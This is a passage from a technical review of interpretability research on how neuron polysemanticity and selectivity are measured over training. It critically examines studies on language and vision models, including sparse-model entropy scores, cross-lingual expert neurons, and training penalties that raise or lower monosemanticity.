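A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks seems to combine two unrelated concepts, but it may simply be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how common this is. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. They then compared the MLP activations that pairs of sentences produced at the word in question. If $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair, the share due to the word itself is

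$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. The value was positive in all nine finished models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, and in GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. On these ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that made a neuron count as polysemantic shared a word form. However, when they adjusted a standard score to account for neurons that detect word forms, only about 10% of GPT-2's flagged neurons changed category, a figure they consider a lower bound.

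They didn't examine checkpoints, but the problem could easily distort a curve over training. If a model learns to recognise words before it learns to tell their senses apart, a score based on senses will start high and then fall. The fall would come from the model learning to use context, not from neurons ceasing to combine unrelated concepts.

### Two entropy scores

Takahashi and colleagues measured average neuron scores at successive checkpoints in a language model they designed to be easy to interpret. After every layer except the last two, the model keeps only the 64 largest entries of the layer's output and sets the rest to zero. The researchers call each entry a neuron. These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, the list of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, rather than hidden units of the MLP blocks.

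The first score, token entropy, treats every token in the vocabulary as a feature. Let $h(i)$ be the neuron's activation at position $i$ of a text with $N$ tokens, and let $d_i$ be the token at that position. Then

$$\mu_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,d_i = d} h(i), \qquad p_d = \frac{\mu_d}{\sum_{d'} \mu_{d'}}, \qquad H_{\text{token}} = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

This resembles the entropy of sensitivities described earlier, except that common tokens count for more, because the sum is divided by the length of the whole text rather than by the number of times token $d$ occurs. A neuron that responds equally strongly to "the" and to "xylophone" therefore gets nearly all its total from "the" and looks selective for it.

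Semantic entropy is meant to show whether the neuron's preferred tokens belong together. Takahashi and colleagues compute it in four steps.

1. Select the tokens whose average activation is above a threshold, set at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of all such averages.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of selected tokens.
3. Sort the similarities into 1,000 bins, weighting each pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies.
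4. Compute the entropy of the resulting histogram, in bits.

They take a low value to mean that the tokens are related. But the entropy of the histogram depends on how much the similarities vary, not on how high they are. If a neuron responds to ten unrelated tokens, all the similarities may be close to zero, so they fall into few bins and the neuron gets a low score. A neuron with only two or three preferred tokens also scores low, whatever the tokens mean.

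In ordinary 24-layer models, the average token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers. It dropped sharply between layers 5 and 7, then rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the sparse models, it stayed between 6 and 7. Assuming natural logarithms, a neuron would have an entropy of 9.4 if its total were spread evenly over about 12,000 of the 32,000 tokens, and 6.5 if it were spread evenly over about 670. Semantic entropy was 4.3 to 4.4 in the ordinary models and 3.0 to 3.7 in the sparse ones.

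Both entropies jumped in the last two layers of the sparse models, where the limit of 64 doesn't apply. This suggests that the limit causes the low scores. The comparison with ordinary models is also a little unfair, because no nonlinear function acts on the individual coordinates of an ordinary residual stream, so little would cause features to align with them.

### The course of training and the "work" neuron

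Takahashi and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, and plotted both entropies for layer 22 (the last sparse layer) and layer 24. They report that the lower end of the entropy range fell in the sparse layers during training. So at least some neurons became more specialised, though the average entropy may not have fallen as much.

Part of any early fall in token entropy comes from the training program, which phases in the limit over the first 4,000 steps by multiplying every entry outside the top 64 by a factor that shrinks from 1 to 0. Suppose a neuron responds to "work" with strength 1.0, which puts it in the top 64, and to four other tokens, each as common as "work", with strength 0.2, which leaves it outside. Its token entropy (in natural units) falls from 1.30 at the start of the phase-in to 0 at the end, even if none of its weights change.

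The best-known example from the paper is neuron 894 of layer 22, which ends up responding selectively to the token "work". Because the residual stream carries each coordinate from layer to layer, Takahashi and colleagues could follow coordinate 894 across layers as well as over training. During the first 1,000 steps, only the lower layers responded selectively to "work" at this coordinate, but later nearly all layers did.

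They also tested whether the neuron affects what the model writes, by adding a constant to the neuron's activation at every position. The model then continued "Once upon a time" with text about a huge power plant, a challenging project and an engine. This shows that the neuron influences the output, but the text is about machinery at least as much as employment. The neuron might represent a concept, or the word "work" in all its senses, and tracking its response to the token can't distinguish the two. The neuron was also chosen because it was specialised in the finished model, so its history was bound to end in specialisation. A neuron chosen at random at step 1,000 might have become less specialised.

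The limit also reduces performance, which is another reason to doubt that ordinary models develop in the same way. The table compares 24-layer models with 2,048 coordinates. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. ARC-Easy and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests on which guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
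| Perplexity on held-out training text | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 11.7 | 22.0 |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 64% | 33% |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 37% | 28% |

On ARC-Easy, the sparse model lost most of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracies as competitive. An ordinary model can use all 2,048 coordinates at once, and it may partly rely on combining features in ways that a limit of 64 rules out.

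### Neurons that come to serve several languages

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) examines whether ordinary multilingual models, mainly BLOOM-560M, represent "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately or learn one concept for all three.

They started with 200 concepts, each a word sense from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. For each concept they collected between 100 and 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and used a model to translate them into the other languages. A neuron's score for a sentence is its highest activation on any token. To measure how well the neuron detects the concept, they ranked the sentences by this score and computed the average precision, which is 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it. The 500 neurons with the highest average precision are the concept's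 "experts" in that language.

In the untrained network, the first layer had more experts than any other, presumably because neurons with random weights can still respond to particular words. By step 1,000 the first layer's share was even larger. By step 100,000 the distribution had shifted, with a dip around layer 10 and two peaks in later layers, and it hardly changed afterwards. Overlap between languages developed mainly in layers 10 to 17. Eventually, about a sixth of the 500 experts for a concept in one language were also experts for it in any other given language, whereas two random sets of 500 from BLOOM-560M's roughly 98,000 MLP neurons would share only two or three.

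Over the same period, the layers came to differ more in how clearly they represented the language of the text. Up to step 10,000, a simple classifier could identify the language almost equally well from any layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% from the first layer, and it was lower from the middle layers than from the final ones. There was no public checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the timing is approximate and it is unclear whether the changes were sudden. Riemenschneider and Frank found similar trends in the larger BLOOM-7B1.

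To test whether the experts influence the model's output, the researchers set all 500 experts for a concept to their typical activation on sentences containing it, and let the model write freely. At step 10,000, experts chosen from Spanish sentences about earthquakes produced Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, they mostly produced English text about earthquakes. This is decent evidence that the later experts as a group represent the concept and not just Spanish words for it. It is weaker evidence about single neurons, because the sixth that are shared might be enough to set the topic, after which the model could default to English, its most common training language.

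Whether these changes made neurons more polysemantic depends on the list of concepts. Suppose a neuron responds only to "casa" at step 10,000 and equally to "casa", "house" and "Haus" at step 400,000. Its $P$ rises from 1 to 3 if the listed concepts are words, but stays at 1 if they are meanings. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which compares models of different sizes, gives a similar example in which a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species. The token entropy of the "casa" neuron would also rise, so a model that was learning more general concepts could appear to be getting worse.

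Counting concepts per neuron can't settle the matter for the expert method, because the method always selects exactly 500 neurons for each concept. With 200 concepts, it makes 100,000 selections, so the average neuron is an expert for about one concept in each language at every checkpoint, including step 0. Only the distribution can change, for example if a few neurons become experts for dozens of concepts while most are experts for none. The average is also fixed for Wilam's 169 sets of Python neurons. Each set contains 5% of the neurons, so the average neuron is always in about 8.5 sets.

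### Relearning a removed concept

In an older experiment, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*) trained DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each one responded to location names and to other words, and removed the top half by setting their weights to zero. They then retrained the models for eight epochs and saw neurons take on new roles.

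Lo and colleagues follow the neurons with two measures, saliency and similarity. Saliency is a neuron's position in the ranking, in groups of 100, rescaled so that the top group scores 1. Similarity is the cosine similarity between two averages of word embeddings, one for the five tokens that most activated the neuron before pruning and one for the five that most activate it at the time of measurement. They treat a value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

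The table shows DistilBERT during retraining. F1 scores range from 0 to 1, measure how well the model finds names, and are averaged over three runs. The last column lists the tokens that most activated neuron 4148, in layer 5.

| Stage | F1 | Most activating tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| After pruning | 0.034 | Not reported |
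| 2 epochs | 0.915 | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | Maltese, Palestinian, Nuremberg, Egyptian, Nordic |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

Most of the recovery took two epochs. The neurons most salient for locations had been concentrated in the last layer, but afterwards they were most concentrated in layer 4. Neurons that became salient tended to have responded to something similar before, though Lo and colleagues warn that this relationship is loose. They conclude that neurons become polysemantic during retraining because they take on the removed concept while keeping aspects of their old ones.

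Neuron 4148 only weakly supports that conclusion. Before pruning, its top tokens had little in common, so it already looked polysemantic. After eight epochs, four of its top five tokens concerned nationalities or regions, so a score based on the spread of top-activating examples would probably have fallen. "Bronze" is the only clearly unrelated token that came back, and it was missing from the top five at epochs 2, 4 and 6. Because the list is so short, a small change in activation can make an old concept seem to vanish or return.

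The two measures can't show polysemanticity either. Saliency is a ranking, so some neurons always score 1, however weakly they respond to locations. Similarity can't distinguish a neuron that adds a concept from one that switches to a related concept. For example, if a neuron keeps its old concept and gives equal weight to a new one whose embedding is at right angles to the old, the similarity is 0.71. A neuron that replaces its old concept with one that has a similarity of 0.71 to it gets the same score.

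The DistilGPT2 results raise a further doubt, because the neurons ranked highest for locations were less important to the task than random ones. Removing the location neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. After eight epochs of retraining, the model without location neurons reached an F1 of 0.507, well above the original 0.434. The original model had trained on the task for only three epochs, so some of the apparent recovery probably came from the additional training.

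### The closest evidence from Pythia and OLMo

No published study seems to track a polysemanticity score for each neuron across the checkpoints of a Pythia or OLMo model, though two come close.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, looked for neurons in Pythia-70M that distinguish German from English. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already found monosemantic language neurons in the finished model. At each checkpoint, Quirke and colleagues measured each neuron's F1 at the activation threshold that best separated the two languages. 229 neurons, about 2% of the total, exceeded 0.85 at some point in training. Most of these began to separate the languages around checkpoint 10 and no longer did so by checkpoint 15. If the numbering starts at zero and includes every public checkpoint, these are steps 512 and 5,000.

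F1 measures how well a neuron detects one feature and doesn't show what else the neuron responds to, so the decline in F1 doesn't establish that the neurons became more polysemantic. They may have taken on other features, but F1 would also fall for a neuron that narrowed from German in general to one German word ending, because it wouldn't activate on most German text.

Neuron 669 in layer 3 developed differently, with its F1 reaching 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Quirke and colleagues measured its importance by fixing its activation at its average for English text. This raised the model's loss on German by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. Most of the 229 neurons had no noticeable effect on the loss. An unweighted average across neurons would therefore show German selectivity peaking early and collapsing, even though the one neuron the model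 came to rely on was still improving.

For OLMo, the nearest thing to a per-neuron curve comes from Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They score a neuron from its weights alone, without running any text through the model. Multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into predictions gives a number $z$ for each token, which shows how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it. The score is the kurtosis of these numbers:

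$$K = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z - \bar{z}}{s}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

where $\bar{z}$ is their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. It is zero for a bell curve and high if the neuron affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. Avrahamy and colleagues use high kurtosis as a sign of monosemanticity. As a check, they scored neurons that earlier researchers had found to promote a single concept. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 95% of random neurons from the same layers in OLMo-7B, and than 90% in Llama-2-7B.

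They then followed the median kurtosis in each layer of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model over 4 trillion training tokens. It began near zero, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, with the highest values in layers 15 to 20 and the final layers. This is good evidence that neurons quickly come to affect the output through a small set of tokens, but weaker evidence that they become monosemantic, because kurtosis doesn't depend on whether the tokens are related. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a neuron that promotes 20 related tokens by 20 times the background variation has a kurtosis of about 47. If it also promotes 20 unrelated tokens just as strongly, its kurtosis rises to about 72. If it instead divides the same total strength, measured by the sum of squares, between the two groups, its kurtosis falls to about 23. Kurtosis also doesn't reflect what activates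 the neuron, so the "John" neuron described earlier could look monosemantic.

Much of the recent work on checkpoints follows directions in a layer's activations instead of neurons, apart from experiments that suppress monosemantic neurons in Pythia models to improve performance. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) follows these directions across many checkpoints at once, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied seven models, including three Pythias and OLMo-1B, at eight checkpoints each. They broke the activations into fitted directions and looked for a small set that would preserve the model's predictions. Typically, about 7% of the available directions were enough, which could be true whether or not the neurons were monosemantic.

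The missing curve of neuron polysemanticity over training would not be hard to produce. Pythia-70M has 12,288 MLP neurons, so scoring each one at all 154 checkpoints would require computing about 1.9 million scores. Foote's clustering method works on GPT2-small, which is somewhat larger. The checkpoint at step 0 would provide a null baseline.

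## Experiments that change selectivity during training

Researchers test whether selective neurons help or hinder a network by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the neurons' selectivity scores up or down, then comparing the result with a network trained without that term.

A selectivity score used in the training loss must vary smoothly with the weights and be quick to recompute at every step. The class selectivity index meets both conditions. Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it, so a count of features above a threshold is unsuitable because it stays constant and then jumps. Scores that require searching a whole dataset for a neuron's top-activating examples are impractical because the search would have to be repeated at every step.

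### Lowering class selectivity at little cost

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged within each convolutional layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They left out the output layer, which has to be class-selective, and trained 20 networks with different random seeds for every setting.

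Earlier researchers had mostly silenced selective neurons in finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos object that this tests only a network that has already learned to use those neurons. This method can also miss something important if many neurons do the same job, because silencing one of them has little effect. Changing the loss tests whether a network needs to learn selective neurons.

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
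|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | Rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 20-fold | Falls about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Cut 5-fold | Falls about 0.5% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Cut 10-fold | Falls about 1% |

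Encouraging selectivity was harmful. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell at even the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested and dropped to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

A network might satisfy the penalty without losing anything useful. For example, a neuron can lower its index by adding a constant to all its responses. If it averages 1.0 for the class it responds to most and 0.5 for the others, its index is 0.33. Adding 1 to both averages lowers the index to 0.14, and the next layer can subtract the constant. A network could also move its selectivity from single neurons to linear combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using a measure that ignores both kinds of change, and found that the penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other. They also searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest class selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew,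 except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty seems to have removed class selectivity from most of the network, but in those two layers it may only have moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them.

These results are weaker evidence about polysemanticity. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and by the formula given earlier, a neuron's class averages add up to about 97 times the largest one at an index of 0.35, and 128 times at 0.22. A typical neuron therefore responded to many classes with or without the penalty. The experiment shows that broadly responsive neurons can become even broader without harm, but it doesn't test what happens when a neuron that responds to one feature takes on a second.

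### An early peak in ResNet-50

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues studied the course of training to find out why networks learn class-selective neurons if they don't need them. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs and computed the selectivity index after every epoch on the 50,000 validation images. A ResNet-50 has some initial layers followed by four modules, numbered 4 to 7 in the paper, each containing several blocks of layers.

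Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4 to 6, it then fell over the next few epochs and drifted slowly towards a final level of about 0.4 in module 6 and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. In module 7, the one nearest the output, it stayed high, at about 0.7. Ranadive and colleagues had expected selectivity to rise quickly and then level off, as accuracy does. They also saved a network ten times per epoch and found that selectivity had already risen after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the first epoch.

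The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a ResNet-50 also peaked after the first epoch, but it rose mainly in later layers, whereas class selectivity rose in every module. Most of the fall in class selectivity happened by about epoch 5, while the MIS kept falling until the end of training. The scores also measure different things, since a neuron that detects a colour can have a high MIS and a low selectivity index. This shared peak, in one architecture trained on one dataset, is therefore only limited evidence that networks in general become more monosemantic and then less so. The pattern varies even among ResNets. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, Ranadive and colleagues saw the early rise in class selectivity only in modules 6 and 7.

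To find out whether the network uses its selective neurons, they set more and more of a module's neurons to zero, starting with the most selective, and measured the loss of accuracy. They then repeated this in random order. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, while random removal did about the same damage throughout. The trend was less clear in module 5. In all three modules, random removal did more damage than removing selective neurons at every epoch, but in module 7 removing selective neurons did more damage throughout.

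Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network is close to linear in its first epochs, so that crude class detectors in early layers can contribute almost directly to the output. They found that module 4 and the later layers represented images similarly during the first few epochs and much less similarly afterwards. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the later layers relied on the class detectors.

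### Does the early peak matter?

Ranadive and colleagues next trained networks with the selectivity penalty on modules 4 to 6, using $\alpha = -20$, and varied when the penalty was active. The main comparisons cover the first 20 epochs, with five networks per condition.

| When the penalty was active | Accuracy compared with an ordinary network |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Clearly lower |
| From epoch 5 onward | Almost the same |
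| From an epoch between 1 and 4 onward | Similar |
| From epoch 0 onward, over 60 epochs | Never catches up |
| During the first four epochs only | Catches up by about epoch 20 |

They conclude that class selectivity is crucial during the first epoch, and they also found the timing effect in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. But the last row of the table counts against the strongest version of this conclusion. A network with no selectivity peak for four epochs still recovered once the penalty was removed, so the peak can't be necessary for reaching normal accuracy. It may only make early learning faster.

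The harm might also come from the size of the penalty. At $\alpha = -20$, an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the cross-entropy loss from guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes ($\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$). A penalty this large could disrupt a network that hasn't yet learned anything, even if selectivity had no special role. At $\alpha = -1$, starting the penalty at epoch 0 made little difference. Encouraging selectivity during the first epochs also reduced accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity, but accuracy would also fall if any strong interference at the start were harmful. A useful control would be to apply an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property from epoch 0.

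It is also unclear how specifically the penalty targeted class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos computed it on each batch. If Ranadive and colleagues did the same, their batches of 256 images would have covered about 226 of the 1,000 classes, mostly with one image each. The penalty would have discouraged strong responses to individual images, whether or not the neuron favoured a class. Measured selectivity did fall, but other properties that the network needed early in training may have fallen too.

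### Suppressing unusual activations

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) wanted to discourage monosemantic neurons without needing a list of classes or features. They hypothesized that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. As evidence, they showed that silencing neurons that detect French in three Pythia models raised the loss on French text less in the larger models. But a larger model may have more neurons for French, in which case losing one would matter less even if all of them were monosemantic.

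Their score, which they later call the Monosemanticity Score, compares a neuron's activation $z$ on the current input with its past activations:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the mean of the past activations and $S^2$ is their variance. The idea is that a monosemantic neuron stays near its usual value until its one feature appears, and then deviates sharply.

The program doesn't need to store the past activations. If it has seen $m$ values with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and a batch of $b$ new values has mean $\mu'$ and variance $v'$ (dividing by $b$), the updates are

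$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{m\mu + b\mu'}{m+b}, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \frac{(m-1)v + bv'}{m+b-1} + \frac{mb(\mu-\mu')^2}{(m+b)(m+b-1)}$$

Old activations become misleading as the network changes. After a set number of steps $n_f$, the program therefore gives all past batches together the weight of only $n_f$ batches, so the newest batch always has a weight of $1/(n_f+1)$ in the mean.

The score depends more directly on how rarely a neuron activates than on how many features activate it. If a neuron is either on or off, and is on for a fraction $p$ of inputs, its score when on is $(1-p)/p$. A monosemantic neuron whose feature appears in 10% of inputs scores 9. A neuron that responds to five unrelated features, each in a different 1% of inputs, scores 19, so it looks more monosemantic. Only the high scores carry information, because dividing by the variance makes the average over all inputs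 almost exactly 1 for every neuron.

Wang and colleagues found that it isn't enough to replace a high activation with the neuron's mean. If the program treats the replacement as a constant, training can't adjust the weights that produced the activation. If it instead subtracts a constant from the activation, the weights can change, but usually in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a neuron has a mean of 1 and an activation of 7, which helps the network recognise a cat. The program subtracts 6, the later layers receive 1, and training tries to raise this to 2. It does so by raising the original activation from 7 to 8. Their solution, Reverse Deactivation, passes on

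$$z' = -z + (\bar{z} + z)_{\text{fixed}}$$

where training treats the part in brackets as a constant. The later layers still receive 1, but raising this to 2 now requires lowering the original activation from 7 to 6.

They applied this while fine-tuning existing models, by default to only the highest-scoring neuron in each batch. The language model BERT's average score on a set of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 when they tuned the method's settings. More than two fifths of the tuned gain came from one of the nine results, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Three sizes of the image classifier Swin gained between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points with tuned settings. A rainfall-forecasting model improved by about 0.5% on one error measure and 4% on another with tuned settings, but hardly at all with the default ones.

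There is little direct evidence that monosemanticity fell. In the largest Swin model, one training update with Reverse Deactivation lowered the scores of the selected activations by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small effect to a low learning rate. The experiment doesn't show how much more polysemantic the finished models were, or whether this change caused the gains.

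### Inhibition while training Pythia

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, applied the idea to language models from the start of training. They first checked the score on neurons that other methods had identified as detectors of one of nine languages, nine programming languages or nine kinds of text. These neurons mostly scored much higher when their feature was present. This check is reasonable but easy. If nine features are equally common, an on-off neuron scores 8 if it responds to one of them and 3.5 if it responds to two. Features in ordinary text differ greatly in frequency, so a high score is less informative there.

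Their method, L2E, adds a small penalty, $\log(z - \bar{z})^2$, for each of the highest-scoring 2% of activations in the two middle layers. It doesn't use Reverse Deactivation. They trained three sizes of Pythia for 14,300 steps, a tenth of the usual number, and compared the results with ordinary training and with 20% dropout. The table shows average accuracy on three question-answering tests (ARC-Challenge, PIQA and SciQ), calculated from the published results.

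| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Ordinary | Dropout | L2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0 | 46.7% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 5 | 39.1% | 39.3% | 40.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0 | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 5 | 44.2% | 44.1% | 44.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0 | 56.4% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 5 | 46.7% | 46.8% | 47.1% |

L2E outperformed ordinary training in every row, but by only 0.5 to 1.8 points, and each gain apparently comes from a single training run. On ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so differences there mean little. On ARC-Easy, where the models did much better than chance, L2E lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by as much as 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons resemble rote memory, which helps with easy questions and hinders reasoning on hard ones. This explanation is less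 convincing because the models could not answer the hard questions.

They also tried Reverse Deactivation in the same setting, and it reduced average performance in all three models by 3.5% to 16% of the ordinary result. They think it works only if the network has already learned useful activations. L2E and Reverse Deactivation have the same aim but had opposite effects on performance, so the gains from L2E may depend on details of the penalty unrelated to monosemanticity.

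It is also unclear what L2E suppressed. In the trained models, the cutoff score for the top 2% of activations was around 5 to 5.6, with or without the penalty. If activations followed a bell curve, 2% of them would score above 5.4. The penalised activations may therefore have been the ordinary extremes of broadly active neurons, rather than sharp responses to a single feature. Wang and colleagues also applied L2E to the output of each transformer block, not to the hidden units of its MLP. They count 5,242,880 neurons in a layer of Pythia-2.8B, which is its 2,560 output coordinates multiplied by 2,048 token positions. As with other ordinary residual streams, there is little reason to expect features to align with these coordinates.

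### The case for encouraging monosemanticity

Other researchers argue for the opposite intervention, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, describes the question as unsettled.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. By a measure based on neurons' input weights and biases, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. L2E's measurements, published later, do show monosemanticity declining with size across six Pythia models, so the relationship seems to depend on the measure used.

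Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization. They added the penalty $\|zz^\top - I\|^2$, which is lowest when activations are uncorrelated. On a test of avoiding toxic text, the share of answers that GPT-3.5 rated acceptable rose from 44% to 56% for the base Llama-2-7B model and from 30% to 43% for its chat version, but only from 56% to 57% for Llama-3-8B.

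These are large gains for the Llama 2 models, but they don't show that monosemantic neurons are beneficial. Rotating all of a layer's activations together changes what each neuron responds to but doesn't change this penalty. It also doesn't affect Yan and colleagues' measure of how much activations differ between inputs. Their experiment therefore supports making activations more varied, whether or not the features align with neurons. They also tried an L1 penalty, which depends on the neurons' axes. It beat ordinary preference training in only five of nine comparisons across three tests and three models.

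Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found a clearer benefit when the training labels were wrong. They trained a ResNet-18 on images without labels, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. In one version they kept the outputs non-negative, which made each output respond almost exclusively to images of one class. In another, they passed the ordinary outputs through a sparse autoencoder. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

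| Outputs | Correct labels | 90% of labels randomly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |

There was no gain with correct labels but a large one when most labels were wrong, perhaps because a classifier memorises errors less easily when the outputs separate the classes well. The non-negative version also did better when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on few labels, scoring 3.9 points higher with a tenth of the training data. However, both interventions make the outputs sparser as well as more monosemantic, and either change might explain the benefit.

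According to Ranadive and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos found in later work that raising class selectivity helped networks resist adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to fool them, while lowering it helped with naturally occurring distortions. Measuring performance only on clean images with correct labels could miss both effects.

Abedsoltan and colleagues' results suggest another possible advantage of specialised neurons. In their theoretical setting, as the number of clusters grows, a network that can devote neurons to separate clusters needs far fewer examples than a method that learns a single low-dimensional representation for all of them. But they compared different kinds of models and didn't prevent neurons from specialising in an otherwise identical network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from specialisation.

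Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made small networks more monosemantic without raising their loss by changing which of several possible solutions training reached. The more monosemantic solutions had moderately negative biases, which make neurons harder to activate. Where such solutions exist, a difference in average score between two networks doesn't necessarily mean that one performs better.

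### More concentrated circuits, equally mixed neurons

All these researchers set out to change how selective or distinct activations are. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, instead changed how neurons relate to their neighbours. They arranged the 384 outputs of each attention layer in a vision transformer on an imaginary 16 × 24 grid, and added the penalty

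$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \|\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j\|^2$$

where the sum covers neighbouring neurons and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$. This encourages neighbours to have similar weights. They trained three networks on ImageNet-100 at each of three strengths.

For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 neurons that responded most strongly to it. They recorded these neurons' activations on an image of the class, copied them into the network while it processed an image of another class, and measured how much the output changed. They then divided that change by the change from copying the activations of 16 random neurons.

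| Penalty $\alpha$ | Effect relative to random neurons | Mean distance between the 16 neurons | Mean monosemanticity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The penalty made the selected neurons more influential relative to random ones, but their monosemanticity score hardly changed. The score is $1 - H/H_{\max}$, where $H$ is the entropy of a neuron's responses across the 100 classes. At every penalty strength, the average score corresponds to a neuron that responds equally to about 34 classes.

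Influence increased in all three networks trained at the highest strength. Ranka and colleagues report $p < 0.0001$ for this increase when they treat all 60 combinations of class and network as separate observations, but $p = 0.08$ when they compare only the three networks at each strength, so the statistical support is weaker than the first figure suggests. The neurons also formed loose groups. Random sets of 16 neurons have a mean distance of 10.62, and even under the strongest penalty the selected neurons were only about 6% closer together than random sets. At $\alpha = 0.1$, their influence had already risen substantially with no significant change in distance.

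Ranka and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoders used 11% fewer active entries to describe the layer at the highest strength, which they take as tentative evidence of less superposition. Accuracy also fell, and they acknowledge that the two changes are hard to separate. They describe an autoencoder that allows 32 active entries at a time but report averages above 1,100, so it is unclear how sparse these descriptions were.

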